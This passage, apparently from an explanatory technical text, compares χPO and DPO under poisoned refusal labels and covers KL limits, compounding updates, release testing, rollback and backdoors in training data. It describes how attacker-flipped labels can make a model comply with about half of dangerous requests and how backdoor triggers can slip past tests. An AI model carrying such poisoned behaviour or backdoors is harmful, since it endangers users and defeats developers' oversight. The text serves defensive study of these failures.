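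Safety behaviour is often in the same position, because a model that usually refuses may still comply now and then. When 100 of the 150 refusal pairs carry the attacker's wrong labels, solving the χPO objective at $\beta=0.1$ gives a refusal rate of 48%, compared with 0.9% for DPO. The model would still comply with about half of the dangerous requests. Raising $\beta$ to 1 keeps the refusal rate at 87%, but makes the model learn more slowly from every other label.

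A limit on the average KL divergence can also allow a large change on a rare topic. Suppose training raises compliance from 10% to 94% on dangerous requests, which make up 0.1% of prompts, and changes nothing else. The divergence on those prompts is 1.9, but the average over all prompts is only 0.002. Developers should therefore measure the change separately for sensitive topics.

### Small steps, release tests and rollback

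A developer can limit each update and collect new feedback before the next one. After one χPO update, the story appears in 0.8% of answers to the email request, or about 80 times in 10,000 requests. Independent raters could judge some of those answers, and their labels would correct the reward estimate before the story became common.

Without new labels, limiting the size of each update only delays the problem. If the developer repeats the χPO update with the same faulty reward, using the latest model as the reference each time, the story's share rises from 0.8% to 5.6%, then 36%, then 99%. To prevent this, the developer can also limit the total distance from an older version that has passed safety tests. The developer has to loosen that limit deliberately as the model improves, or it will preserve the older version's faults.

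Tests before release, such as those Cursor runs on each new version, can block an update that training has allowed. The test prompts need to be chosen for specific risks, because a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain only about one on a topic that makes up 0.1% of use. Even if the model passed 1,000 tests on that topic without a failure, this would show only that its failure rate there is probably below 0.3%. Ordinary prompts may also never include a backdoor's trigger.

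Rollback limits how long a bad update stays in use, as when OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But if the developer keeps training on its logs after restoring the old model, conversations with the withdrawn version, and reward models trained on them, could teach the next version the same behaviour. The developer therefore needs to record which model wrote each response and which data went into each update. If the problem is a backdoor, several releases may already contain it, and the developer needs to restore a version from before the poisoned data entered training.
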